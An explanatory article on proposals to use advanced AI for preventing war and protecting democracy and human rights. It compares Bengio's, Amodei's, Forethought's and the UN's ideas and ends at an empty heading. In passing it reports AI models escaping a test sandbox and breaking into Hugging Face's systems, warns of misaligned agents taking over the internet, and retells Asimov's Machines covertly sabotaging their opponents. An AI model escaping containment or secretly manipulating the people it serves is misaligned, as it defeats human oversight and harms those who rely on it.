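# Using advanced AI to plan for preventing war and protecting democracy and human rights

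## What does it mean to have an AI plan for peace, democracy and human rights?

Artificial intelligence (AI) planning for peace, democracy and human rights is the proposed use of highly capable AI systems to work out how governments and other bodies could prevent wars, defend democratic institutions and protect basic rights. Researchers, company leaders and officials have proposed versions that range from using AI as something like a research assistant for diplomats to giving it powers that now belong to states.

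An invented crisis makes the differences easier to see. Two neighbouring states, A and B, both have nuclear weapons. An explosion kills forty soldiers at one of A's border posts. A's generals blame a militia that B funds. B denies it and moves its missile launchers out of their bases overnight. A's intelligence service cannot tell whether B is preparing to fire or only hiding the launchers so that A cannot destroy them. The cabinet meets at six in the evening and has to decide by morning. Someone at the meeting asks a very capable AI system for a plan that will keep the country out of a war.

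That request could mean at least five things:

- A forecast. How likely is B to attack within three days if A does nothing, and how likely if A bombs the militia's camp? The answer is a pair of probabilities. One such forecast proves little either way, but over hundreds of them anyone can check the calibration, meaning whether the events that the AI put at 20 per cent happen about one time in five.
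- A list of options. Telephone B's leader, propose a joint inquiry into the explosion, pull two brigades back from the border, hit the camp, wait. The AI attaches likely costs and the cabinet chooses.
- A full strategy, which is a sequence with branches: make the call tonight, offer the inquiry if B's leader picks up, keep the brigades where they are until the launchers go home, and so on through all the cases in which B does something else. Each branch rests on a guess about B's reaction to the step before. A strategy therefore contains dozens of forecasts, and nobody will ever test most of them, because events follow only one branch.
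- A negotiated text that B would sign as well. Thinking harder in A's capital is not enough for this. Someone has to find out what B will accept, and B has reasons to hide it.
- Enforcement. After the signing, someone must watch the launchers and make a breach costly. The AI might read the satellite images and, if it concludes that B has cheated, impose a penalty.

Used loosely, the word "plan" covers all five, but they require quite different things. A negotiator has to persuade people, which a forecaster doesn't need to do, and an enforcer needs authority more than brilliance.

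### AGI and the present level of AI

Many hopes of this kind rest on a future system usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A workable definition is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI, and people often use the term to mean different things.

Part of the dispute is about whom to compare the machine with. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, require the level of the median human or better in any cognitive function. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as the standard and score AI against it by adapting human psychological tests in ten domains, each worth 10 per cent. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses an economic standard, quoted by Caporal in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in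 their filings*: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects comparison with humans altogether, because it holds that human cognition is not meaningfully general.

Whether AGI has arrived depends on how it is defined and measured. Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 a score of 27 per cent and its GPT-5 of 2025 a score of 57, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they were general even when they were not very good. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though Axios' *"Welcome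 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called AGI "not a super useful term", according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*.

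For planning, the most important disagreement about the definition of AGI is probably over autonomy. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the well-educated-adult definition leaves open whether good answers to prompts are enough. A system that only answers questions could count as AGI on some readings and be useful to A's cabinet that evening. But it could not run a week of talks with B, because it would have to keep working unprompted and remember on Friday what B's envoy let slip on Tuesday.

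Present AI systems can complete tasks alone that would take a person hours if a 50 per cent chance of success is acceptable, but only much shorter tasks if it is not. The best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explains it as the time that people need for software tasks which an AI solves with 50 per cent probability. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours (margin of error 5 to 60 hours), but only about 70 minutes at 80 per cent success. Results on everyday company work are lower. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now complete unaided 46 per cent of the research tasks that would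 take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that 80 per cent success holds only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for badly posed tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

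All these figures come from software and office research, and how far they carry over to statecraft is unknown. One hint comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while work that calls for judgement lags behind coding. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plan for A's cabinet looks much more like those tasks than like code that either runs or fails. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra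 solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, though this is one person's impression.

Public tests may also lag behind the most capable models that exist. METR examined Anthropic's research for eleven weeks and found, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that scores for the company's models, the newest of which was still unreleased, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Outsiders can do little to check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A government with access to an unreleased model could have a better planner than the published scores suggest.

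### Adviser, delegate, enforcer

An AI can play three roles in a crisis. An adviser proposes plans and people decide on them. A delegate negotiates or acts for someone, within limits. An enforcer carries out decisions with its own authority. The roles differ in how much people can check or limit the AI's actions before they take effect. They depend little on how capable the system is, since the same model could fill any of them.

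Suppose the AI makes one mistake on the night of the crisis. It thinks B is moving its launchers to prepare an attack, when B is only hiding them.

If the AI is an adviser, the mistake appears in the cabinet's briefing. A minister who knows B's army may object that it did the same thing during an exercise two years ago, and the plan changes. The danger is that nobody objects, because it is three in the morning, the strategy has sixty branches, and the system has been right all year. Lazar and Pascal, citing decades of research on automation, call it "a doomed project" to automate a task and then rely on people to step in at critical moments. That is a fair description of a cabinet with only twelve hours to decide, though it seems too strong for one with time to consult its own diplomats and spies.

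If the AI is instead a delegate, A authorises it to exchange messages with B overnight, on condition that it offers no more than two brigades and makes no threats. The misreading now shapes messages that no minister has seen. The AI demands that the launchers return by dawn, and B's generals read this as an ultimatum. A can disown the message in the morning, but B may already have acted on it, and B has learned from the exchange how far A was prepared to go.

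Limits help only if the system keeps to them, and events in 2026 give reason to doubt that it will. In July it emerged that OpenAI models under test had escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios. A high average success rate would not be enough reassurance either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the failures of AI agents as heavy-tailed, which means that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A delegate that sends 500 sensible messages and one ultimatum has a success rate of 99.8 per cent, despite the harm the ultimatum could do.

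Suppose that the crisis passes and the two states sign an agreement to keep the launchers in their bases, with an AI as enforcer. Each side deposits a large sum with a third country, and the AI watches the bases and can give one side's deposit to the other without anyone's approval. One day B drives some launchers out for repairs, the AI again mistakes this for preparation for an attack, and B loses its money over a breach that it did not commit. B can appeal only afterwards, when it may already be angry. The AI's threats are credible because neither government can block a penalty, but this also makes its mistakes hard to stop. If the governments could overrule the AI, B could block a penalty whenever one was due, and A would have little reason to trust the arrangement, which was meant to let the two sides trust each other.

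A system may not stay in the role it started in. Lazar and Pascal expect that if AGI turns out to be better than people at the tasks of governing, people will be strongly tempted to let it choose which tasks to pursue, and then to let it set a society's priorities. They picture this as an "absent-minded walk", with no rebellion by the machine. In A's case, it might start with a minister who, after a few good briefings, suggests that the AI send the messages itself to save time. The only support Lazar and Pascal offer for this prediction is how easily people defer to today's flawed computer systems, but the prediction is plausible because each step would look sensible to the people taking it.

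### War, democracy and human rights

An AI also needs to know what it is planning for, and each of the three goals is less definite than it sounds.

War is sustained, organised armed violence. It is interstate when governments fight each other and civil when a government fights an armed group inside its own country. Researchers usually set the threshold by the number of deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project whose figures much of the field relies on, records an armed conflict from 25 battle-related deaths in a year and a war from 1,000. The forty deaths at A's border post could already pass the lower threshold, though nobody in the cabinet would say that a war had begun. Nuclear war is a separate category because of the weapon used, whoever is fighting, and because it has almost no precedent. The only nuclear attacks were the two American ones on Japan in 1945. The wording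 of the goal changes the plan, because a strategy for avoiding nuclear war might accept a week of shelling along the border that would be unacceptable if the goal were to avoid any war.

A working definition of democracy has three parts: elections that the people in power can lose; checks, such as courts, legislatures and a free press, that can stop or expose them between elections; and civil liberties, such as speech and assembly, without which the other two don't work for long. The underlying idea, according to Lazar and Pascal, is that the people are sovereign, stand as equals and govern together, at least through representatives. By that standard, a country where an AI made excellent decisions that voters could not reverse would not be a democracy. The goal of protecting democracy therefore limits the AI that does the planning as well as the people it plans against.

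Of the three goals, human rights are defined most exactly in writing. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of principle. Two treaties adopted in 1966, in force since 1976, bind the states that ratify them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights including life, fair trial, free expression, the vote and freedom from torture. Governments may suspend some of these in a public emergency, but never the ban on torture. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and an adequate standard of living, which states are expected to achieve progressively, as far as their resources allow. China has signed the first covenant without ratifying it, and the United States has done the same with the second, so two governments that instruct an AI to "protect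 human rights" may mean different lists of rights.

The goals can also conflict. In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, then stopped and left Saddam Hussein in power. At the ceasefire talks in March, the Iraqi generals asked to keep flying their helicopters because the bombing had wrecked the country's roads and bridges. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, agreed and allowed armed helicopters too. Saddam's forces then used them to help put down uprisings in the south and north, killing tens of thousands of people by most estimates. The ceasefire ended the war between the states but was a catastrophe for the Iraqis who had risen against Saddam, although a march on Baghdad would also have killed a great many people.

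An AI told only to stop the fighting would have had no reason to question the helicopters. A's cabinet could run into the same problem. If B's ruler is a dictator, the easiest way to get the launchers back into their bases may be to promise to hand over the dissidents who have fled to A. The cabinet mentioned only war in its request, so unless someone adds to it, the AI has to guess what A would refuse to trade away, and may guess wrong.

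## Who has proposed this, and what would the AI be asked to do?

In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", computers called the Machines plan the world economy in the mid-twenty-first century, and war has disappeared because nobody has much left to fight over. Officially the Machines are advisers. People feed them data, receive an answer and may ignore it. Then a canal falls behind schedule, a mine produces too little, and the official who coordinates the world's regions suspects sabotage. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the Machines themselves are responsible. They can predict who will disobey them and allow for it in their next answer. They have also been arranging small failures so that their opponents lose their positions, because they have concluded that humanity would come to harm without them. Calvin thinks this may be wonderful, and the official is horrified.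 Nobody in the story decided to let the Machines rule, but people had come to depend on their advice.

Recent proposals are less sweeping, and they disagree most about who should control the AI.

### Defensive AI from a network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed AI systems that would defend people against other AI systems. Bengio is a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. The attackers would be "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals. Some might serve a criminal or a dictator, and others would be misaligned, meaning their aims differ from those their developers or users intended. Bengio expects regulation to miss some of them because some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies will cut corners when they compete, and terrorists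 will ignore the rules.

Bengio gives examples of the attacks defenders would face. Chatbots could study what people post online and then try to change their political opinions one person at a time. Millions of computer viruses could attack together in a way no human team could coordinate. An AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio thinks people would need help from an AI at least as clever as the attacker. This AI would defend against attacks rather than assist with diplomacy, so it would have nothing to suggest to A's cabinet about B's launchers. It would also have to be a delegate with wide limits, since nobody could approve each step of a defence against a million viruses.

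The proposal includes protecting democracy for three reasons. First, democracy and human rights matter in themselves and are easily lost, and AI would help any government that wanted to watch and police its citizens. Second, Bengio thinks authoritarian rulers put their own power ahead of public safety. Third, he thinks they make worse decisions because nobody corrects them. He compares authoritarian government to maximum likelihood training, in which an AI settles on the single explanation that best fits the data, and democracy to Bayesian training, in which it keeps all the plausible explanations and weights each by its probability.

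Suppose the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that B is only hiding its launchers and 40 per cent likely that it is preparing to fire. A dictator who treats the likelier explanation as fact does nothing. A cabinet that considers both possibilities looks for a step that would be tolerable in either case, such as telephoning B's leader. Democracies do not always reason this well. In 2003 the American and British governments invaded Iraq after insisting that it had banned weapons, and open debate in both countries did not correct the error in time.

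Independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies would build the defensive AI, mostly with government money. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set safety standards, and Bengio would link it to a global institution such as the United Nations (UN) so that a few rich countries did not hold all the power. The laboratories would share their methods with one another but keep many of them secret from everyone else, because a rogue AI could read anything they published. Bengio wants several laboratories so that if one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory accidentally produced a rogue AI, the others would have systems of similar strength to oppose it.

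Sharing methods may also lead laboratories to build the same hidden fault into all their systems. The secrecy fits poorly with the aim of protecting democracy, since voters could not inspect what they were paying for. The laboratories would also have to stay independent of governments while working closely with their security agencies, which seems hard to keep up once a war threatens. The biggest gap, which Bengio acknowledges, is that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe, so the defensive AI could also turn rogue.

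Bengio has since given governments a larger role. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, he argues that they should have substantial visibility into AGI development and control over it, possibly through partnerships with companies. He still favours a network of non-profit laboratories, but he now also hopes that treaties could reassure authoritarian states with nuclear weapons, which might do something desperate if they feared losing the race to superhuman AI. There is currently no reliable way to check whether a country is keeping such a treaty, so he suggests building the checks into the hardware on which AI runs.

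His idea of the AI itself has changed more. In 2025 Bengio and several colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and he founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. A Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use Bayesian inference with those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could also check other AI systems' actions before they were taken. It would estimate the chance that an action would do harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was below a limit. Bengio had already said in 2023 that an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has fewer commercial uses.

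A Scientist AI would be a useful adviser to A's cabinet, though it would only make forecasts. The check on harmful actions suits a crisis less well, because it works best when doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing might carry a 10 per cent risk of war and the telephone call a 6 per cent risk, so a limit of 5 per cent would forbid the call and leave A with the worse option. The cabinet would have to compare the risks instead. If it asked the AI about ten thousand plans and chose the one with the best odds, it would in effect be using the forecaster as a planner. The AI would also probably have overestimated the chosen plan's odds, since errors in a plan's favour help it to come first.

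### A coalition with the strongest AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, centred his proposal on states. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour peace or democracy in the same way. AI can help any side in a conflict, and it will probably make the propaganda and surveillance that dictators rely on much more effective.

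Amodei proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain a clear advantage over its adversaries. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it (the "carrot"), much as the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off accepting the same offer than competing with a stronger coalition.

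This plan uses AI to strengthen the coalition and leaves the planning for peace to people. Amodei says the coalition would need "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the carrot and the stick, and he does not suggest that an AI make them. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that governments should not hand their economic policy to an AI even if it could manage it, which the governments in Asimov's story had done.

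Amodei would give the AI more to do within countries. One of his examples is an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on people. Everyone living under a dictatorship would have access to this adviser, and the government would be unable to block it. In democracies, AI could help judges to decide more impartially, monitor courts and police for violations of basic rights, look for common ground among citizens and help people to obtain the public services they are entitled to. Amodei calls these "somewhat vague ideas" and is less sure of them than of his predictions about medicine. The adviser for people under dictatorships could also work against the aim of peace, because a ruler such as B's would probably regard it as an attack on his government.

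The strategy depends on the coalition keeping its lead and on its adversaries preferring the bargain to a fight. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but that they would have to stop China from evading export controls and from training its models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic would gain commercially from such a policy, so its estimate needs support from someone with less at stake. Bengio would keep commercial and national advantage out of his laboratories for similar reasons, whereas Amodei's coalition depends on close cooperation between governments and AI companies. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further and calls the whole strategy "fundamentally flawed".

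By the autumn of 2026 Amodei had become more open to cooperation with rivals. In June, according to The Decoder, he was still presenting cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents might do. He feared that such a group could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

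The slowdown has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

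Amodei attaches a condition to the third step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on the chips that China can buy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated in November that he wants to coordinate with China on AI safety and keep the export controls. He also welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. China might well refuse to slow down on Amodei's terms, since it would be agreeing to stay behind. A narrower exchange, such as warnings about AI systems that have escaped control, would require much less of either side and seems more likely to last.

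### Tools that arrive before the dangers

Forethought, a research organisation, is less concerned with which country leads than with the order in which inventions arrive. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) is a list of protective uses of AI together with an argument for developing them early. Its subject is existential risk, which means the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. The tools fall into three groups:

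- Epistemic tools help people to see what is coming and to judge what is true. They include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps people to think through moral questions. If A and B both trusted the same forecaster because of its record, they might at least agree on how badly a war would go.
- Coordination tools help people to reach agreements and keep them. An automated negotiator could take in each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. An AI inspector could provide structured transparency, an arrangement in which an inspector learns one specific fact from confidential data without seeing or passing on the rest. It might confirm that B's launchers were in their bases and tell A nothing else about them.
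- Risk-targeted tools deal with particular dangers. They include AI that does research on AI safety, AI that protects powerful models from theft and AI that watches for new pathogens.

These tools could fill all three roles. For example, a forecaster is an adviser, and a negotiator may be a delegate. Forethought also suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions, though neither Bengio nor Amodei proposes this. Forethought expects inexpensive AI reasoning to make some laborious methods practical. An AI could examine a huge range of possible agreements and estimate how each possible group of countries would view them, which no foreign ministry has the staff to do overnight.

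The argument for speed is that a government or a charity might get a neglected tool built many months or even years earlier. Companies will build most of the valuable tools soon after they become possible, so nobody can bring one forward by decades. But companies have less reason to build some tools, such as AI that inspects missile bases, which would make very little money compared with AI that writes software. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can decide whether the protection or the danger comes first.

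Suppose that in two years AI will be able to forge a perfect video of B's leader ordering an attack, but AI able to expose such forgeries will arrive six months later. During those six months, a forgery could start a war. Developing the detector three months sooner would halve the dangerous period, and developing it seven months sooner would eliminate it. Someone could do this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying the forger might require the consent of everyone able to build one.

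Forethought suggests several ways to make a tool available sooner. Developers can collect training data for it, write tests of how well it works (such as a benchmark for negotiation), and build software that gets more out of existing models. They can also persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for protective work. Sometimes the main obstacle is that the interface is clumsy or that the institution which ought to use the tool does not trust it. Forethought judges that perhaps 30 per cent of the people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on this area.

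The argument is strongest when protection and attack require different technology, which may not be true in A's case. An AI that reads satellite images to confirm that B's launchers are at their bases also shows A where to aim. Such a tool is called dual-use because it serves harmful ends as readily as good ones, and developing it sooner also brings the danger sooner. Forethought recognises several dangers of this kind. A small clique could use coordination tools to take power and keep it. Tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding, which could start a race to extort concessions, and humanity might commit itself to a bad choice before it knew better. Work on useful applications might also speed up AI in general. It is therefore much easier to argue for a forgery detector than for a satellite inspector or an automated enforcer.

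### An assistant for mediators and peacekeepers

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, would give AI the smallest role. On 24 November 2026 he addressed a Security Council debate on conflict resolution and new technology. allAfrica (2026) reported that the Council was considering how new tools could strengthen mediation, peacekeeping and early warning (forecasting where political violence is likely so that someone can act before it begins).

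According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, Guterres said that AI could predict food shortages and displacement after disasters, find landmines and improve the planning of UN peace operations. Faster analysis could give mediators better evidence and help missions protect civilians. Mediators could also consult thousands of people instead of the small group they hear from now. He added that no tool can replace the human relationships and trust that a settlement depends on. If the UN sent an envoy to A and B, the envoy might use AI to compare the witness accounts of the explosion and to ask people in the border villages what they could accept, but would hold the talks in person.

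Guterres also set limits. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying humans must always keep control over life-and-death decisions. He called the possible integration of AI into nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe" and repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. These limits rule out an AI enforcer that could use force, but they do not clearly rule out one that only moves money, like the AI that holds the deposits in A and B's launcher agreement.

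Much of the speech dealt with AI as a threat to peace. Guterres warned that a fabricated voice or video can derail a peace process, and that parties will not agree on peace if they cannot agree on what is real. Forethought wants fact-checking AI for much the same reason. Guterres put more weight on institutions, calling for common standards for the most advanced systems, shared methods for verifying risks, independent oversight, and direct lines between governments to keep misunderstandings from growing into wars. Two UN initiatives would support this work: a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence.

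All this depends on states that the UN cannot command. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Guterres asked governments at a summit in Barbados to begin talks on managing AI risks together. He also warned that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. Those countries and companies would have to accept oversight that restrained them more than anyone else. The UN has no frontier AI of its own, so its mediators would probably depend on the companies whose power worries Guterres. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the talks.

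The table sets the proposals side by side, with Bengio's and Amodei's later ideas in separate rows.

| Proposal | Role given to the AI | Who controls it | Goal | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, defensive AI (2023) | Delegate that counters attacks by other AIs | Non-profit laboratories in several democracies | Survive rogue AI and keep democracy | The defender can be stronger than the attacker and still be safe |
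| Bengio, Scientist AI (2025) | Adviser, and a check on other AIs | Whoever asks the questions and sets the limits on risk | Get useful predictions from an AI that has no goals of its own | An AI can be very capable without becoming an agent |
| Amodei, coalition (2024) | Source of military and economic strength, and adviser to courts and citizens | Democratic governments and AI companies | Put democracies in the lead and spread democracy | The lead lasts and adversaries accept the bargain |
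| Amodei, slower development (2026) | None, since the AI is the thing under control | Companies, outside evaluators and governments | Gain time to make AI safe | Rivals also slow down, and others can verify it |
| Forethought, protective tools (2025) | Adviser, delegate and, for some treaties, enforcer | Differs from tool to tool | Prevent existential catastrophes | Protective tools can come first without helping attackers as much |
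| Guterres, UN uses (2026) | Adviser | Mediators, UN missions and member states | Prevent and settle conflicts | Powerful states accept common rules and oversight |

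## How would an AI produce such a plan, and how could anyone check it?

Most of the proposals leave out how an AI would get from a cabinet's question to a plan. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) partly fills this gap by describing a tool for "scenario planning on tap". The tool would automate an exercise that armies and foreign ministries now run by hand. Experts play the rival leaders, and an organiser rules on what happens after each move. This takes so much expert time that few groups can play the same crisis more than a handful of times. The tool would play it hundreds of times before A's cabinet had to decide. Forethought thinks developers could already build a basic version with existing language models.

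### One crisis, four hundred times

The cabinet types in a description of the crisis and the step it has in mind, such as a telephone call to B's leader with the offer of a joint inquiry. The tool then prompts the cabinet for details missing from the description, such as whether B ordered the explosion, the militia acted alone, or old ammunition went off by accident. The cabinet can choose an answer, write its own, or let the detail vary from run to run. Mistakes at this stage are easy to make and hard to spot later. If a general who is sure of B's guilt enters it as a fact, every simulated future starts from that assumption, and the tool never looks for a plan that would suit the situation if B were innocent. Letting every detail vary creates a different problem, because ten details with three possible answers each make 59,049 starting situations, and 400 runs would cover fewer than 1 per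 cent of them.

Next the tool works out which people and forces matter, doing background research where necessary. It may miss someone. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By most accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. A scenario planner in Washington would have had no reason to include Arkhipov alongside Khrushchev and Castro.

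The simulation then moves forward in turns, with a language model playing every actor and choosing their moves. The model can base its portrayal of B's leader on his speeches and past behaviour. But A's cabinet most needs B's private information, meaning what B knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide, and very little of that is in any text. Language models have also sometimes escalated simulated crises in ways that are hard to predict. Using the same model for both leaders could have the opposite effect, because each will probably understand the other's signals better than real leaders do, and the simulated crisis will have too few misunderstandings.

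After the actors have moved, a "game master" model determines what happens next, such as whether the call calms B's generals or a nervous patrol opens fire. Forethought warns that systematic bias here "would contaminate everything downstream", and small errors add up quickly. Suppose the crisis lasts ten turns and the true chance of war breaking out is 5 per cent at each. The chance of war over the whole crisis is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. A game master that used 8 per cent per turn would produce a figure of 57 per cent, and one that used 3 per cent would produce 26 per cent. Reading the transcripts would not show which game master was right, since all three would produce believable stories.

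Running the crisis hundreds of times reduces the effect of luck but does not correct bias. With 400 runs, a result of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about five points either way. That margin covers only chance variation between runs, not errors in the game master's judgement. Repetition can also miss rare disasters. An outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in 400 runs, so the tool would have to search for such outcomes deliberately.

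Finally, the tool searches the runs for turning points. It might find that war followed in 55 per cent of the runs in which A's aircraft patrolled the border and in 20 per cent of the others. The cabinet could then ask the tool to rerun the crisis with the aircraft grounded. The tool would assemble a strategy by repeating this for many possible moves and keeping the best one at each branch. But if it tests 200 features of the runs at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about ten useless ones will look important by chance. Fresh runs would expose most of those, but not a turning point that exists only in the game master's picture of B. The list of turning points is also dual-use, because someone who wants a war could use it to choose moves that make war more likely.

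Forethought would add historical data and, where possible, mathematical models of things such as how fast a missile unit can move. Better forecasting should also improve the game master. Forethought thinks the tool could help broaden people's thinking even without much validation. That seems right for a cabinet that has considered only two options, as long as nobody treats the 40 per cent as a measurement.

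### Why a plan is harder to score than a forecast

Anyone can score a forecast by waiting to see what happens. Developers can collect thousands of such results and train the AI on them, which is partly why AI forecasters now roughly match the best humans on ordinary questions.

A plan depends on conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular action and are harder to make than ordinary forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI forecasters. About a year before the article, the institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its staff expected gradual improvement, but they thought AI was still behind the top human forecasters on conditional questions and were working on a better test.

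An accurate conditional forecast can still lead to bad advice if it doesn't show the cabinet what its order would cause. Suppose that governments that pull troops back from a border rarely end up at war. They may pull back only when they already expect peace. An AI could then correctly predict that war is unlikely if A withdraws its brigades, even though ordering the withdrawal would do nothing to prevent war.

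Forethought points out that nobody can check a planner's scenarios about 2030 until 2030. By then the cabinet will have followed only one branch of the plan, and the outcome may not show whether it chose well. If A telephones and there is no war, B may never have meant to attack, and if war comes anyway, the call may still have been the best choice available.

Publishing a prediction can also change what happens. Suppose A's AI publicly predicts a 70 per cent chance that B will attack. B's generals may conclude that A is about to strike first and attack before it can, which makes the forecast look right even though it helped cause the attack. Or the warning may lead to mediation that prevents an attack, so the forecast would seem mistaken.

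### Two thousand years of observation

It is also hard to check whether a plan has made a rare event less likely. If a plan cut the chance of a war between great powers from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, that would be an enormous achievement, but almost nobody would be able to tell that it had happened.

A common statistical standard allows a useless plan to pass as a success no more than 5 per cent of the time. This is a one-sided test, since it looks only for a fall in the number of wars. The standard also requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting a plan that really works, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. On the normal curve, these two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations. If each year counts as 1 for war and 0 for peace, the standard deviation of a year's result is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the yearly chance of war. That comes to 0.0995 when p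 is 1 per cent and 0.0705 when p is 0.5 per cent. The number of years needed is therefore:

n = [(1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.842 × 0.0705) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)]² = (0.223 ÷ 0.005)² ≈ 1,990

Counting wars gives nearly the same answer. Over 2,000 years, we would expect about 20 wars without the plan and 10 with it. A reasonable test would count the plan as a success if there were 12 or fewer. A useless plan would pass this test about 4 per cent of the time, and the effective one about 79 per cent.

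These figures are optimistic, because they treat the original 1 per cent as known and assume that nothing else changes for twenty centuries. If historians had to estimate the old rate from an equally long period without the plan, each period would have to last about 3,700 years. A century of peace would be only weak evidence that the plan works, because it has a 37 per cent chance of happening without the plan and a 61 per cent chance with it. Someone who initially gave the plan a 50 per cent chance of working should raise that to about 62 per cent after a peaceful century.

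Effects on more frequent events can be tested sooner. Suppose A and B have twenty border incidents a year, 30 per cent of them lead to troop movements, and a hotline is supposed to halve that share. By the same formula, a test would need about 50 incidents, which would take two and a half years. It would show whether the hotline makes incidents less likely to lead to troop movements, but the cabinet would have to rely on theory to judge whether that also means fewer wars.

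### Checking a plan before anyone acts on it

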